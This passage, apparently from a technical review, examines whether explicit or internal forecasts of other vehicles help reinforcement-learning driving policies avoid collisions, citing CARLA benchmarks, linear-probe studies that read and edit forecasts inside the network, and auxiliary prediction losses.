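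| PlanRL | 0.31 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.58 ± 0.27 | 67 |
| Roach with emergency braking | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.43 ± 0.31 | 68 |
| PlanRL with emergency braking | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.36 ± 0.21 | 70 |

Across the six towns, PlanRL reached its destination more often than Roach but hit vehicles just as often. Some of its higher success rate probably comes from getting stuck less often (0.04 times per kilometre, compared with 0.12 for Roach).

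CaRL's results are hard to interpret because Lim and colleagues didn't retrain it, and its developers had trained it with a different vehicle and a different version of CARLA. In Town 1, CaRL hit stationary objects 0.45 times per kilometre, which PlanRL never did, so CaRL may have had trouble controlling an unfamiliar car. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully fair.

The emergency rule cut PlanRL's collisions with vehicles by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.14 per kilometre. After 10 million steps, the policy was evidently still failing to avoid many collisions that a simple check could prevent. A filter based on forecasts might prevent them too. Lim and colleagues suggest that PlanRL already brakes well enough without the rule, because the rule raised its success rate by only 3 points in the six towns. The rule also lowered PlanRL's average route completion from 99%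 to 93%.

Roach's measured collision rate also varies widely between laboratories. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.12 collisions with vehicles per kilometre for their own Roach, while Lim and colleagues retrained it and measured 0.31 on a similar set of routes. That gap is larger than GP3Net's apparent advantage over Roach, so it is even less certain that GP3Net's advantage comes from its predictor.

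### Forecasts inside the network

A policy without a separate predictor may still compute forecasts within its own network. Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3 s step encourages the policy to look far ahead, since a collision one minute away still counts for 82% of its penalty. Its value network assigns low values to dangerous situations, such as standing still in front of a car approaching at 36 km/h. The policy also took a different route when an obstacle blocked the road 156 m ahead. Neither result shows that the network predicts where another car will be, because a value is a single number and the obstacle didn't move.

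Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for such forecasts directly. They trained policies by self-play, much as Cornelisse and colleagues did, and then froze them. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the policies' internal activations which of 64 squares, each 12.5 m wide, another vehicle would occupy 1 to 4 s later.

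The inputs already indicate roughly where a car is going, so Jeon and colleagues trained a second probe on them for comparison. A network can't add information to its inputs, but it can make a forecast easier for a probe to extract. The table shows how much better the probe on the network's activations did than the one on the raw inputs. Scores are macro F1 from 0 to 100, which penalises both wrong predictions and missed positions and weights every square equally.

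| Training scenes | Collisions with vehicles (%) | Probe gain, 1 s ahead | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The policy trained on the most scenes had the fewest collisions, but its activations barely improved the probes' predictions for 3 and 4 s ahead. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy represents mainly the near future and discards information about the distant future. They also note that it receives only one frame, which limits how far ahead it could predict.

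Jeon and colleagues trained the probes on more data in the later rows, so the decline might also simply mean that the raw-input probe caught up. A linear probe also can't detect a forecast that the network stores in a more complicated form. The probed policy collides several times as often as Cornelisse and colleagues' policy, so the results may not apply to the best self-play policies.

The policy's exact inputs are also unclear. Jeon and colleagues list the "goal position" of surrounding vehicles, but this is probably a misprint for "position", because the list doesn't include those vehicles' current positions. If it isn't a misprint, the policy received the vehicles' destinations, which would give away much of their future movement.

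### The last second before a collision

Jeon and colleagues also compared the probes' signal for each square 4, 3, 2 and 1 s before collisions with its average over whole episodes. If the policy had anticipated the danger, the signal should have strengthened early in the squares around the other vehicle. For the reinforcement-learning policy, the strongest increase came mainly in the last 10 steps, or 1 s. An imitation-trained policy showed the same pattern.

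Detecting a conflict 1 s ahead is often too late, because even at 10 m/s a car may need 2.5 s to stop. A separate predictor that detected the conflict 3 s ahead could give the policy time to brake, so adding one seems most promising in these situations.

However, the analysis covers only episodes that ended in a collision, so it leaves out conflicts that the policy anticipated early and avoided. The late signal may therefore be typical of the policy's failures but not of its driving in general. Jeon and colleagues could have tested this by comparing collisions with near misses that began in the same way. The reinforcement-learning policy also collided so rarely that many squares had too few cases to analyse.

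In another test, Jeon and colleagues removed surrounding vehicles at random. The policies left the road more often when the ego vehicle was alone, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The policies had trained almost entirely in traffic and may have learned to use other cars to tell where the road goes. A policy can therefore respond strongly to nearby vehicles without using them to predict collisions.

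### Editing the internal forecast

To test whether the policy uses the forecasts that the probes read, Jeon and colleagues changed them. Each probe defines a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a future position. They added this direction to the activations for another vehicle:

g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σₛ wₛ

Here g is the original activation pattern, wₛ is the direction for the chosen position at future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the change. A second set of probes reads the ego vehicle's future positions, which Jeon and colleagues interpret as its plan.

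In 53 cases, the reinforcement-learning policy received a new forecast, for example one that placed another car in the ego vehicle's path, and its plan adapted in 32 of them. In the other five cases, the correct forecast replaced a wrong one, and the plan improved every time. In total, the plan changed as intended in 37 of 58 cases, or 64%.

This is evidence that information about other vehicles' futures influences the policy's plan, but Jeon and colleagues report no overall success rate for random edits. In the few examples they show, random edits sometimes left the plan unchanged and sometimes disrupted it. Without that rate, it is hard to tell how many of the 37 changes depended on the content of the new forecast.

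Correcting a wrong forecast is the closest equivalent to adding a better predictor, but five cases are very few. If corrections worked only 55% of the time, all five would still succeed in about one in 20 such tests. For the two imitation-trained models, corrections worked in 8 of 16 and 7 of 13 cases.

Jeon and colleagues also judged the outcome only by a plan that a probe decoded from the network. They didn't let the edited policy keep driving in the simulator to count its collisions. The decoded plan might not match the actions the policy would have taken, and a plan that looks safer might cause a different collision later. Running the same scenes with and without corrected forecasts would show whether the corrections prevent crashes. If the corrections used the true future from the simulator, this would be an oracle test for forecasts inside the network.

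### Prediction as a training task

Prediction can also help train a policy that later drives without making explicit forecasts. One option is an auxiliary task, in which the network learns to drive and to predict other vehicles' positions at the same time. Training then minimises a combined loss:

L = L_RL + λL_pred

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, L_pred is the prediction error, and λ sets the weight of the prediction error. Reinforcement learning and prediction share the layers that process the observation. Alternatively, the designer can pre-train those layers to predict something such as an occupancy map, then start reinforcement learning from the resulting weights. In both cases the designer can remove the prediction output after training.

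Predictions provide a training signal far more often than rewards do. If ten vehicles in one of Cornelisse and colleagues' scenes were in view of each other for the whole 9 s, each could practise predicting the other nine one second ahead at about 80 moments. That would give each vehicle over 700 examples, while it might receive a single reward. Late in training, only about one vehicle in 200 collides, so there are few collisions to learn from.

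Gigaflow has a similar problem. Most of its traffic becomes so routine that the value estimates are nearly perfect and the policy learns little from it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard about 80% of the steps before updating the policy. Adding a prediction task wouldn't necessarily solve this, because routine traffic is also easy to forecast.

An auxiliary task can also compete with driving for a network's capacity. A small network might use much of its capacity to predict cars that will never come near the ego vehicle. Jeon and colleagues' best-driving policy seems to have kept little information about positions 3 or 4 s into the future. Training it to keep more could give it earlier warnings, or could take capacity away from something more useful. Jeon and colleagues suggest using auxiliary tasks to improve a policy's understanding of other vehicles, citing work by Jiachen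 Li and colleagues (2024) on inferring other drivers' internal states.

This approach also allows a cleaner experiment than most of those in the earlier sections. Two policies could have the same network, observations and reward, and differ only in whether their training includes L_pred, so the forecast can't supply information that the other policy lacks. Testing pre-training requires one more control, because the pre-trained network was trained on additional data. A third network could be trained on the same data to reconstruct the present scene instead of predicting the future one. If it drove equally well, the benefit would come from the extra data rather than from prediction.

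Existing planners that use prediction in training don't settle whether it improves collision avoidance. The Scene-Rep Transformer learns a predictive summary of the scene, but comparing it with DAD-RL can't isolate the effect of prediction because the whole planner differs. Lim and colleagues describe Think2Drive, which learns a model of how traffic develops and trains its policy inside that model. They credit it with much more efficient training but don't include it in their own tests. During training, *SPACeR* adds a reward for driving like a human, calculated by a separate model trained on a large scale, but its main comparison is with policies that learn by imitation.

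*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test because it compares policies trained by self-play with and without a small amount of recorded human driving. Learning to imitate a driver amounts to predicting what that driver will do next, but here the predictions are of the policy's own actions rather than other vehicles' paths.

When trained by self-play on 100 maps without human data, the policy had a collision rate of 34.6% among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data lowered the rate to 22.4%, while adding three hours instead lowered it to 25.5%. The stated errors, about one percentage point, are what one would expect from testing a single policy on 2,000 drives, so they probably don't include differences between training runs. Those differences might explain why 30 minutes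 of data worked better than three hours. Adding maps reduced collisions more than adding human data did. Without human data, the collision rate was 10.1% with 1,000 maps and 7.6% with 50,000.
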